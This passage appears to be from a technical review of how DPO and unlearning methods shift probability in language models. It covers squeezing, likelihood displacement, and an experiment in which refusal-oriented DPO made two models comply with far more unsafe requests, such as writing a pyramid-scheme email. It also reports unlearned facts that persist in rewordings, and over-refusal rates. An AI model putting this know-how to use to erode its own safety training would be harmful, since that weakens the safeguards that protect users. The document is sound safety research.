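By contrast, Razin and colleagues also proved that if the hidden state $h$ is frozen, so that only the token vectors change, the probability of a chosen one-word answer can never fall. The slope of the chosen word is then proportional to $(1-\pi^++\pi^-)\|h\|^2$, which is never negative. Their formulas also imply that every word outside the pair has the same slope, $(\pi^--\pi^+)\|h\|^2$. DPO therefore cannot favour "Yes" over any other word outside the pair, so it cannot produce the kind of reversal seen in the one-word experiments. Yuan and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about the chosen word, for a model whose probability is spread evenly over some of the vocabulary.

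In the three-word example, the vectors and probabilities imply a hidden state of about $(1.87,3.21)$, with a squared length of 13.8. The table compares the initial slopes for DPO and for gradient ascent on "Never" when only one part of the model changes. These slopes are calculated from the formulas and omit the common factors for step size and loss weight.

| What changes | Training | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
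|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | DPO | −0.04 | −1.08 | +0.86 |
| Hidden state | Gradient ascent | −0.07 | −1.15 | +1.21 |
| Token vectors | DPO | +2.8 | −24.8 | −11.0 |
| Token vectors | Gradient ascent | +2.3 | −22.6 | −8.1 |

All four versions suppress "Never". "Yes" rises in two of them and falls in the other two, and switching between DPO and gradient ascent doesn't change the direction. If the hidden state and the token vectors learned at the same rate, their combined effect would be to raise "No" and lower "Yes". "Yes" rises only if the token vectors learn at less than about 8% of the hidden state's rate, and "No" falls only below about 1.4%. Such low ratios are plausible in a real model, where the parameters of all the layers contribute to the hidden state, but the actual ratio can't be determined from this example.

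The bottom row is an instance of the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland described for a softmax on fixed inputs to explain why every response they tracked during DPO became less likely, including responses similar to the chosen one. They showed that when gradient ascent lowers the probability of one word, the most likely of the other words always becomes more likely. In general, likely words tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger if the suppressed word was already rare. Whether this improves safety depends on the model's most likely opening. If that opening is a refusal, suppressing a harmful opening makes the refusal more likely and the other harmful openings less likely. If it is compliant, suppressing a rarer compliant opening makes the model comply more often.

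### The dispute over squeezing

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement. In the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, the upward push on the chosen word always outweighs the squeezing, so the chosen word cannot fall. Ren and Sutherland replied briefly that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences, and that Razin and colleagues' conclusions align well with their own.

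Razin and colleagues are right about one-word answers, but their proof does not cover longer ones. All positions in an answer use the same token vectors, so training on one position changes the scores at others. The chosen response can therefore become less likely even if every hidden state is frozen. Squeezing can also happen without the chosen response becoming less likely, so it matters for gradient ascent and NPO too.

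Later papers mostly accept the squeezing effect but disagree about its cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes it to rejected answers that the model already distinguishes from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected answer can stay disproportionately large. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that rare rejected answers make squeezing worse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that lowering a rejected answer's likelihood makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. The one-word case with a frozen hidden state contradicts this, because squeezing can occur there without displacement.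 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of squeezing used the model with free hidden states, so the two sides disagree less than their first papers suggest.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a different argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The argument relies on the fact that, for answers sampled from the reference model, the average log ratio of the trained model's likelihood to the reference model's is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. But chosen responses are not a random sample of the reference model's answers, because raters selected them or they came from elsewhere. The claim that a drop is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the one-word runs in which the chosen word's likelihood ended far above its starting point.

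### Longer answers and paraphrases

With longer answers, the hidden states come into play as well as the token vectors. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected one. Theorem 3 says that, on top of the effects in Theorem 1, the chosen response changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

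The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two general preference datasets. When they are positive, the probability of the chosen response tends to fall if its hidden states resemble those of the rejected one. Setting all the coefficients to one gives the CHES score, which measures how similarly a model represents the two responses.

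Theorem 7 describes any other answer $z$ to the same prompt and is the closest the theory comes to the question about paraphrases. For an answer whose first token differs from the first tokens of both training responses, it gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)\propto c+\langle W_{z_1},W_{y^+_1}-W_{y^-_1}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\beta^-_{k,k'}\langle h^z_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle+\sum_{k,k'}\beta^+_{k,k'}\langle h^z_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

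where $c$ does not depend on $z$, and $W_{z_1}$, $W_{y^+_1}$ and $W_{y^-_1}$ are the vectors of the three first tokens. The first inner product is Theorem 2 applied to the opening word. The two sums compare the hidden states of $z$ with those of the rejected and chosen responses. If the coefficients $\beta^-$ are positive, answers that the model represents like the rejected one become less likely. If they are negative, the same resemblance makes those answers more likely. Razin and colleagues say that it is difficult to assess which sign is typical for general responses.

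The formula for $\beta^-$ shows why the sign can go either way for a paraphrase. At a given pair of positions,

$$\beta^-=\langle e_{z}-p_z,\;e_{-}-p_-\rangle$$

where $e_z$ and $e_-$ are lists with a one for the token that actually appears and zeros elsewhere, and $p_z$ and $p_-$ are the model's probabilities for every token at that position. Suppose the two texts have reached a point where the model's predictions are the same in both, and it gives two synonyms a probability of 0.5 each. If the paraphrase uses the same synonym as the rejected text, $\beta^-$ is 0.5, and at similar hidden states the update makes that word less likely in the paraphrase. If it uses the other synonym, $\beta^-$ is −0.5 and the update makes the word more likely. Here training on one wording directly promotes the other.

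Now suppose that the model gives each synonym only 1% and some third word 98%. Then $\beta^-$ is about 0.94 even if the paraphrase uses the other synonym, so both synonyms fall and the third word gains, which is squeezing again. Suppressing one wording is therefore more likely to lower the other at positions where both are already improbable, and more likely to raise it where the model was choosing between the two, for example because it already gives this answer often and varies only the phrasing.

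Razin and colleagues also note that additional terms generally lower the probability of $z$ if it begins with the same tokens as the rejected response, and generally raise it if $z$ begins with the same tokens as the chosen response.

### Other prompts

Razin and colleagues extended the one-word analysis to several training prompts. Training on an additional prompt $\tilde x$ raises the chosen word of $\tilde x$ and lowers its rejected word on another prompt $x$, in proportion to $\langle h_x,h_{\tilde x}\rangle$, the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. In all three of their models, this inner product was positive for every pair of prompts in the Persona subset from their one-word experiments.

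Training on one prompt influences others through the token vectors, which all prompts share, so the effect should also reach prompts outside the training data. Training a model to begin its reply to one harmful prompt with "No" would then make "No" a more likely opening for other prompts. These would include harmless prompts if their hidden states are similar enough, which could cause over-refusal.

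Adding training data can also make a chosen answer less likely. Suppose the chosen word for $x$ is "Never" and another pair in the dataset prefers "No" over "Yes". If the model already gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes" on $x$, training on the other pair lowers the probability of "Never" on $x$, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other.

### What the free hidden states leave out

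In the simplified model, training on one text can affect another only through the hidden states and token vectors they share. All answers to a prompt share the hidden state used to predict the first word, texts with the same opening share further hidden states, and all texts share the token vectors. In a transformer, texts also share the layers that compute the hidden states. An update that changes how those layers represent a dangerous method at the 50th token could change the hidden states of every text about that method, in any wording and on any prompt. The theorems take the similarity between hidden states at one moment as given and leave out how updating one changes another. That effect could be the main way suppression reaches a paraphrase with a different opening.

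Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the architecture and covers only the instantaneous change, and they leave changes over a full training run to future work. The general coupling rule includes all the layers and does not treat hidden states as free parameters, but it is accurate only for small steps and needs the gradients of the actual network. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers commonly use optimizers that rescale the update for each parameter separately, which changes the inner products and can change which texts become more likely.

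## Training on refusals that made two models comply more

The theorems describe a single moment of training in a simplified model. Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment with real models and full-length answers, in which DPO training meant to increase refusals reduced them. This is strong evidence that probability can move from suppressed texts to harmful answers absent from the training data, but weaker evidence about the effects of suppressing harmful answers, because most of the suppressed texts were refusals.

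### Pairs sampled from the model

Razin and colleagues started with the 450 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They dropped 15 that lacked a human-labelled refusal or a human-labelled compliant answer, and split the other 435 into about 370 for training and about 65 for testing. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these prompts, because developers often continue to train models that already have some safety training.

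The researchers trained each model on its own answers. For each prompt, they sampled two answers of up to 512 tokens, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. SORRY-Bench's judge model then labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response. If the labels matched, the researchers used PairRM, a reward model that predicts which of two answers is better, to pick the chosen response. Picking at random in these cases led to similar results.

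They made one pass over the pairs in batches of 32, about 12 updates, with $\beta=0.1$. They tried five learning rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$ and kept the largest one that left the loss lower at the end of the run than at the start. For both models this was $5\times10^{-6}$, fifty times the rate in their one-word DPO experiments.

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
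| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in mean log-likelihood of chosen responses, DPO | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| Change in mean log-likelihood of chosen responses, IPO | −73.4 ± 11.5 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |

All the figures are for the training prompts, and the ± values are standard deviations over three runs. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from complying with about one in four unsafe prompts to two in three. IPO also made both models refuse less, so the result doesn't depend on DPO rewarding an ever wider gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers.

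The 48.1-nat fall in the table makes a text about $10^{21}$ times less likely, but refusals as a group only became about half as common in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could still refuse in other words. The likelihood of the chosen responses is also a poor guide to safety on its own. When Razin and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only the pairs whose two responses were least alike by a length-corrected CHES score, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses still fell by 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama, yet both models refused more than before.

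### When both answers were refusals

For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, as expected from models that refuse most of the time. On these pairs, which contained no harmful answer, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

One of Razin and colleagues' examples is a request for a promotional email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused in both samples, each time with a short refusal and an offer of other help. The two responses were nearly identical, and PairRM ranked one above the other. After training, the model wrote the email and presented the scheme as an invitation to a health community. Gemma-2B-IT twice refused a request for a plan to help a violent group before training, but afterwards it wrote one with headings and steps.

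These are two selected examples, but the overall figures show that such cases must have been common. Fewer than 30% of the prompts had a compliant answer in their pair, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 66.6% of the prompts after DPO. Even if it complied with every prompt in that 30%, at least another 36.6% of all prompts must have gone from a pair of refusals to a compliant answer, which is more than half of the model's compliant answers. Gemma-2B-IT complied with 45% of the prompts, so the same subtraction gives at least 15%, or a third of its compliant answers. (Both figures assume that the 30% limit applies to each model's data separately.) The harmful answers to these prompts were unseen in the strict sense, because they appeared in neither half of the pair.

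The examples also show that the effect can be indirect. Both of Llama's refusals opened with the same word. In the coupling rule, an identical word after an identical prompt cancels out of $g_+-g_-$, so this pair does not directly train the first word of the reply. Yet the trained model's replies differed from the first word, because it went straight into the email. The change must have reached the first word through parameters that it shares with later words or with other prompts.

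*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found, in tests on many preference pairs at once, that the update from one pair also changed similar answers in the others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of likelihood displacement. Refusals are especially exposed because a model tends to decline very different requests in almost the same words. A refusal rejected for one prompt can therefore be nearly identical to the chosen response for another.

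### When both answers were harmful

The prompts where the model complied twice are the most relevant to suppressing harmful answers. Both responses in such a pair are harmful, and DPO lowers the likelihood of one relative to the other. Razin and colleagues trained both models on only these pairs, and separately on only the two-refusal pairs. In each case the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rate dropped, as it had on the full dataset. The researchers give no figures for these runs.

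Few pairs had two harmful answers, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. If the models refused as often in these pairs as they did when tested before training, then 70% to 74% of Llama's pairs had two refusals, at most 9% had one refusal and one harmful answer, and 21% to 26% had two harmful answers. That last group is about 80 to 95 pairs, or three updates. For Gemma, roughly 9% to 20% of pairs had two harmful answers, which is at most about 70 pairs. These estimates are rough because the researchers sampled the pairs at a higher temperature (more randomly) than the answers they used to measure the refusal rate.

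The result for these pairs has two possible explanations. DPO raises the likelihood of one harmful answer relative to another, which could make a model more inclined to comply. But the chosen harmful answers also became less likely on average. If the rejected ones fell further, as DPO intends, then training lowered the likelihood of both harmful texts, and the model still refused less often because the lost probability went to other answers that were not refusals.

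If a model complied with a prompt in both of two samples, it probably refused that prompt fairly rarely before training, so its refusal rate on such prompts had little room to fall. If the rate fell as much as it did with the full dataset, most of the drop would have to be on prompts outside this subset that the model used to refuse. Training on harmful answers to some requests would then have weakened refusals to others. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues do not say which prompts they used to measure the refusal rate in these runs.

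This is far from a clean test of suppression, which would lower the likelihood of harmful answers without pairing them with harmful chosen responses, then measure how often the model gives other harmful answers to the same prompt. By the estimate above, at most about 33 of Llama's 370 pairs match a refusal with a harmful answer, as ordinary safety training does. When Razin and colleagues used human-labelled pairs that were all of that kind, the refusal rate did not fall.

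Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the two answers in a pair are, in line with Theorem 3. They ranked Llama's training pairs by a length-corrected CHES score, and pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. In Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment, pairs whose answers had the same safety label also hurt training, but they only made DPO less effective, while in Razin and colleagues' experiment they made the models less safe than before.

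### Other explanations for the fall

Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to likelihood displacement. Their experimental design does not rule out a simpler explanation, that a few large and mostly random updates damaged the models' existing safety training.

The random tie-breaking is the main reason to take this seriously. Two answers of the same type to the same prompt are independent draws from the same model. If a coin flip decides which one is chosen, each is equally likely to have either role, so $g_+-g_-$ is zero on average. Every pair has the same DPO weight at the start of training, so the first update from same-type pairs is also zero on average, while pairs with one answer of each type push the model towards refusing. This follows from the formulas, not from a measurement. Since random ties gave similar results, a consistent preference in PairRM's rankings cannot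 be the cause. The fall must come from the randomness of a small sample or from later updates, once the model has begun to tell apart the particular texts it was trained on.

The optimizer may have made this worse. Razin and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. In any one step, a parameter whose gradient is mostly noise therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is consistent. The 12 updates multiplied by the learning rate give $6\times10^{-5}$, six times the same product for the entire 100-step one-word DPO run. By that crude measure, these models moved well past the point where "Yes" had appeared and then disappeared in OLMo-1B, so a longer version of the same early reversal is an unlikely explanation.

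Noise alone doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell in both models, with both losses. The models' safety training may be fragile, so that almost any large disturbance weakens it. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data undid safety training, and they describe their own result as a more extreme case. They don't report a control run that would help separate the two explanations, such as one with the same number of updates at the same learning rate on pairs of harmless answers to harmless prompts. Training on the filtered data at that rate raised refusals, which counts against the learning rate alone having caused the drop, although that run used only a twentieth of the pairs.

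The researchers chose the largest stable learning rate based on training loss, which does not show whether refusals are dropping. In their one-word experiments, they also tried a higher and a lower rate and found similar results. In the refusal experiment, they report refusal rates only for the learning rate they selected. Training at a lower rate might have reduced refusals less, or not at all.

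The lack of retain data is a weaker objection than it first seems, because a model trained only to refuse would be expected to refuse too much. Razin and colleagues make the same point, calling the fall in refusals particularly striking because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. Still, harmless examples might have indirectly protected the model's refusals by keeping it closer to its starting point.

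Some of the non-refusals may also have been gibberish rather than harmful answers. The two published examples are fluent, but Razin and colleagues do not report the models' general ability after training. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) found that DPO with $\beta=0.01$ degraded Llama-3.1's answers so much that its attack success rate no longer measured safety. Razin and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, which earlier work cited in *Suan* found to be about the best value for DPO, so such severe degradation is less likely in their models.

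Judges can also undercount refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared several judges with human labels on ten prompts. ChatGPT-5 agreed with the humans almost perfectly, but smaller open models often missed refusals that were indirect or came with partial help. If DPO had only made the refusals vaguer, such a judge could have reported a drop that a person would not have seen. This could explain some of the 41-point drop, but hardly all of it, because the model was writing emails it had previously declined to write.

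The reported refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. In *MCP Safety Training* (2025), the average refusal rate across repeated answers was about four times the strict refusal rate. This is less of a problem for before-and-after comparisons that use the same judge and settings, like Razin and colleagues', than for comparisons between papers.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that the failure is universal, and they point out that others have used DPO successfully for alignment. Their evidence comes from a few hundred prompts and two 2024 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

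### Safety training in 2025 and 2026

Later papers treat the experiment as established, but nobody seems to have rerun it with pairs sampled from a newer model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the Gemma example to motivate their own method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They do not dispute the original finding, but they disagree with Razin and colleagues about the remedy because they think filtering out pairs with similar answers discards useful information.

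The most direct contrast comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa, who gave base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-3-7B, general instruction training and then ran DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF preference pairs. In Gemma-2, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell sharply during training. Averaged over the models, however, DPO greatly reduced attack success on four sets of harmful requests, including SORRY-Bench. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers in general.

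The chosen responses became less likely in both experiments, but the models erred in opposite directions. Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate DPO's safety. Their method kept the chosen responses about as likely as they were before training and was nearly as safe as DPO, so the fall in likelihood was not what made the models safe either. IPO, which made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less, gave only small safety gains in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiment.

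Several differences could explain the opposite results. Cherednichenko and Klypa started from models without dedicated safety training, so there were few refusals for training to remove. Their answer pairs came from an existing dataset, *SafeRLHF*, rather than from the model being trained. *SafeRLHF* also contains pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, which were rare in Razin and colleagues' data.

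DPO has also made models with existing safety training refuse more, so the starting point alone does not decide the outcome. *MCP Safety Training* concerns harmful requests that are worded to look harmless and exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The base versions of the models, many of them already safety-trained, strictly refused no more than 25% of these requests. After DPO on 4,410 pairs with a refusal as the chosen response, the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, strictly refused about a third. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that refusals rose in five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. None refused more than 35% of such requests before training, and neither DPO nor a safety-specific variant of it took any model above 47%. These gains are modest, and most of the harmful requests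 still got through.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model that had already had supervised safety training, and the model became safer on both test sets. But its accuracy on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 91.84% to 80.67% because it refused too many of them. *CompassDPO* (2026) also found high over-refusal rates on difficult harmless prompts for every safety-training method it compared. If displaced probability generally went to harmful answers, these models should have become less cautious.

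*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that likelihood displacement occurs because the DPO loss ignores unseen responses. It accepts that displacement can lead to harmful behaviour, but holds that DPO still improves a model's output. The evidence from safety training fits this view, and the outcome most likely depends on how researchers build the preference pairs. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO worked better on 5,406 pairs filtered for a clear contrast between the two answers than on the larger original set.

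Even with well-separated pairs, probability can move in ways the refusal rate doesn't measure. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO that preferred refusals to compliant answers. After DPO, the model still refused every harmful prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, but the quality of its refusals dropped. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 32% or 45% of the responses to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, depending on the training data. After DPO, 94% to 95% of the refusals were of low quality. These results are consistent with DPO having moved probability from fluent refusals to clumsy ones.

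## Rewordings of a suppressed answer

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has lost the content of a harmful answer or only one wording of it. Researchers who study unlearning measure the difference more directly. The TOFU benchmark uses biographies of invented authors, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark, and each question has one right answer. Researchers can also train a second model on the same data, leaving out the biographies that the first model is meant to forget, to see how a model answers when it has forgotten them completely.

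### The same fact in a shorter sentence

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget 20 authors, a tenth of TOFU. They trained one copy of the model with gradient ascent and another with NPO, and had both answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

One question asks which language an author usually writes in. The original model answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. The NPO model's top answer still gave the language: "She mainly writes in English." The suppression nevertheless counted as a success on the benchmark's automatic scores. The probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06, word overlap with the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, fell from 0.63 to 0.34. The probability score is a per-token average, so a 20-token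 answer that scores 0.98 has a probability of about two thirds, while one that scores 0.06 has a probability of about $4\times10^{-25}$.

Gradient ascent failed differently. When asked about the professions of another author's parents, the model just repeated the word "always". All three scores were 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting.

To test whether the rewording was a fluke, Li and colleagues collected a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A judge model then rated how close each group was in meaning to the answers that training had targeted. The most likely answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers scored just below that group, above the middle group, and well above the answers of a model retrained without the 20 authors. So after NPO, the model's answers were usually still much closer to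 the targeted ones than if it had never learned those facts.

They also tracked the likelihood of each group during training. Under both methods, the probability of the most likely answers rose at first, while the target's fell. The increase lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent the probability of these answers later fell too, as the model broke down.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*ReLearn*, 2025) ran a similar comparison on a larger model, Llama-2-7b-chat, using TOFU and KnowUnDo, a set of GPT-4-written questions about private information. Their forgetting rate is the share of answers that contradict the original answer or leave out most of its key details, so a rewording that keeps the fact does not count as forgetting. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5. They combined each method with one of two retain losses: ordinary training on the retain data, or a KL penalty for departing from the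 original model's predictions on it.

| Method | Forgetting rate, KnowUnDo | Fluency, KnowUnDo | Forgetting rate, TOFU | Fluency, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 4.90 | 0.03 | 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 0.82 | 4.65 | 0.68 | 3.76 |
| Training on replacement answers | 0.88 | 4.94 | 0.81 | 4.76 |

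With one retain loss, NPO forgot nearly everything but wrote gibberish. With the other, it wrote fairly fluent answers, but 18% to 32% of them did not count as forgotten. Some of those may repeat the original wording, since the rate does not separate repetition from rewording. The last row shows the method Xu and colleagues propose, which does not lower any likelihoods. It trains the model to give vague, harmless answers to reworded versions of the questions. With this training, the model came closest to forgetting the facts while still writing normally.

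The gibberish shows that the probability does not always go to paraphrases. On KnowUnDo, the perplexity of the model's own output fell from 8.60 to 1.33 after gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss, so the model gave the tokens it wrote an average probability of about 75%. Most of the probability had moved to repetition. Xu and colleagues call this a probability seesaw and argue that lowering the probability of the target's tokens indiscriminately disrupts the prediction of the words that follow.

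### Which words gain when one falls

Li and colleagues explain the rewordings by the squeezing effect, a term they took from Ren and Sutherland. In the one-word case that the original proof covers, with a fixed hidden state, one step of gradient ascent changes the scores as follows:

$$\Delta z_i=s\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other word},\qquad \Delta z_-=-s\,(1-\pi_-)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of word $i$ before the step, $\pi_-$ is the suppressed word's probability, and $s$ is the step size multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state. Every other word's score rises in proportion to the probability it already had. After the softmax, a word whose score rose only a little can end up less likely than before.

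Suppose training suppresses "typically" at one position in a sentence where three other adverbs would also fit. The table shows one step with $s=1$ from two invented starting points.

| Next word | Suppressed word is uncommon: before | After | Suppressed word dominates: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "typically" (suppressed) | 10% | 2.7% | 90% | 88.6% |
| "mainly" | 60% | 72.5% | 6% | 6.9% |
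| "mostly" | 25% | 21.3% | 3% | 3.4% |
| "always" | 5% | 3.5% | 1% | 1.1% |

In the first case, "mainly" gains more probability than "typically" loses, because "mostly" and "always" also lose some. A paraphrase with "mainly" becomes more likely and one with "mostly" less likely, although the two mean nearly the same. In the second case, all the alternatives gain. For a small step, the formula implies that another word gains only if its probability is above $\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_-$, which is 33.5% in the first case and below zero in the second.

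A memorized TOFU answer starts out like the second case, since the model gives each of its tokens a probability near one. Early in unlearning, all the alternatives at each position should therefore gain probability. Once the original wording becomes unlikely, the position is more like the first case, and the most likely alternative gains at the expense of the others. This fits the early gains that Li and colleagues saw for the most likely answers, although the formula covers only one word and their training changed the whole network.

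Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent". This wording implies that squeezing results from how training lowers the likelihood of text. The threshold gives a reason for this, because the threshold depends on how likely the suppressed text was initially.

### Rewordings under DPO

Ren and Sutherland also measured how DPO affects rewordings of full answers. They trained small open models (Pythia and Qwen1.5, 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they had ChatGPT rewrite both the chosen and the rejected response in two ways. One version kept the meaning but used different words. The other kept the sentence form but changed the meaning, so it works better as a control than as a rewording.

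The rejected responses lost likelihood fastest, followed by their rewritten versions and then by the rewritten versions of the chosen responses. This order was largely the same across the models. Suppression therefore also reached texts that were absent from training, but more weakly.

The fall alone is weak evidence, because DPO lowered the likelihood of almost every tracked response, including the chosen ones. The gap between the two sets of rewritten texts is more useful. ChatGPT wrote both sets for the same prompts, so the rejected set probably fell faster because it was closer to the rejected responses. That closeness may not depend on shared content, though, since two versions of the chosen response, one with the same meaning and one with a different meaning, fell at a similar speed.

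The same paper's supervised fine-tuning runs also suggest that style matters a lot. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one ChatGPT-written response, other ChatGPT-written responses gained more likelihood than the response that the training text was based on. They found that the models treated all of ChatGPT's texts as very similar, however much their meanings differed. A test that uses one model to write all its paraphrases may therefore partly measure the effect of that model's style.

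During DPO, only the likelihood of the model's own top choices rose clearly. Ren and Sutherland measured it by taking the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, given the chosen text up to that point, and adding up the log-probabilities of those tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen less, from −130 to −90.

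The 50-nat gain is measured on top tokens that each follow the chosen text, not the previous top token. Together these tokens may not form a sentence, so the gain does not belong to any answer the model would write. It shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, but not which complete answers became more likely. Ren and Sutherland point out that the most confident tokens do not necessarily form a preferred response, and they suggest that the concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

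The likelihood of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO when the model had first been through ten passes of supervised fine-tuning instead of one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the longer fine-tuning, which had already concentrated the model's predictions.

### Does the probability have to go to paraphrases?

Li and colleagues argue that lowering the target's likelihood must raise the likelihood of other outputs, that the increase usually goes to answers that were already likely, and that those answers are mostly rewordings of the target. Only the first claim is mathematically necessary, because the softmax does not depend on meaning.

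Their own gradient-ascent run is a counterexample to any stronger claim. Late in training, the target and its likely rewordings had both lost probability, which had moved to repeated words as the model collapsed. When they extended the suppression to the model's own likely answers, the target and its close neighbours also lost probability together, but the model did not collapse.

The second claim has better support, but it is an average tendency. It also explains why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree. The rewordings that rose in Li and colleagues' experiment were answers the model itself had produced with high likelihood. The rewordings that fell in Ren and Sutherland's experiment were ChatGPT's versions of answers from a dataset, and the model had no particular reason to prefer those phrasings. Under squeezing, a model's favourite phrasing gains and most other phrasings lose.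 (The models, datasets and losses also differ, so this is a plausible reconciliation and not a tested one.)

The likelihood of a fixed list of paraphrases can therefore give a false sense of safety, because every paraphrase on the list may become less likely while the model shifts to a phrasing that nobody listed. One result from Li and colleagues may be an example. Their main experiments on the same tenth of TOFU used a memorization score that combines four measures, including the probability of paraphrased answers. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.58 on the 1B model, the same as the retrained model, and matched or slightly beat the retrained model at 3B and 8B, so by that score the forgetting was complete. Yet the judge had found the NPO model's answers much closer to the forgotten facts than the retrained model's. The two results may come from runs with different settings, so the contradiction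 is suggestive at most.

The third claim, that likely answers are rewordings, depends on the model and the question. It holds for a memorized fact such as the author's language, because nearly all of the model's likely answers mention English. If a prompt's likely answers include refusals or unrelated replies, the freed probability can shift to those.

By the coupling rule, suppressing a text also lowers the likelihood of texts with similar gradients, and paraphrases often share words, topic and hidden states with the original. This lowers the likelihood of paraphrases, while squeezing from normalization raises the likelihood of the most likely one. We can't tell from the loss alone which effect is stronger for a given paraphrase.

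### Names that return with their first words

A model may still hold a fact even if it no longer states it in any wording. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had been trained on TOFU and trained it to forget ten authors. They focused on questions that ask for an author's full name. Many of the answers follow the same template, restating the date and place of birth before giving the name. With enough unlearning, the model stopped producing the names.

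The researchers then gave the model the question and the start of the answer, up to the word "is", so that it only had to supply the name. Its accuracy was about 0.9 and stayed high at every stage of unlearning. With ten authors to forget, that is probably about nine correct names. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

To see what unlearning had suppressed, they compared the surprisal of the template words with that of the names. The template's share of the total grew steadily. The questions all resemble one another, as do the answers, so every update lowers the likelihood of the same phrases, while each name appears in only a few examples. The total log-likelihood of an answer fell as intended, but much of the drop was on template words, which reveal nothing. The model retained the name but had become less likely to produce the phrasing that usually leads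 to it.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways and repeated the unlearning with the original answers. This time, the two kinds of word became unlikely at a similar rate. When given the start of the answer, the model produced the name at a rate of 0.3 after 25 steps and 0.0 after that. So suppression can extend to an answer's content, and here varying the prompts was enough to achieve that.

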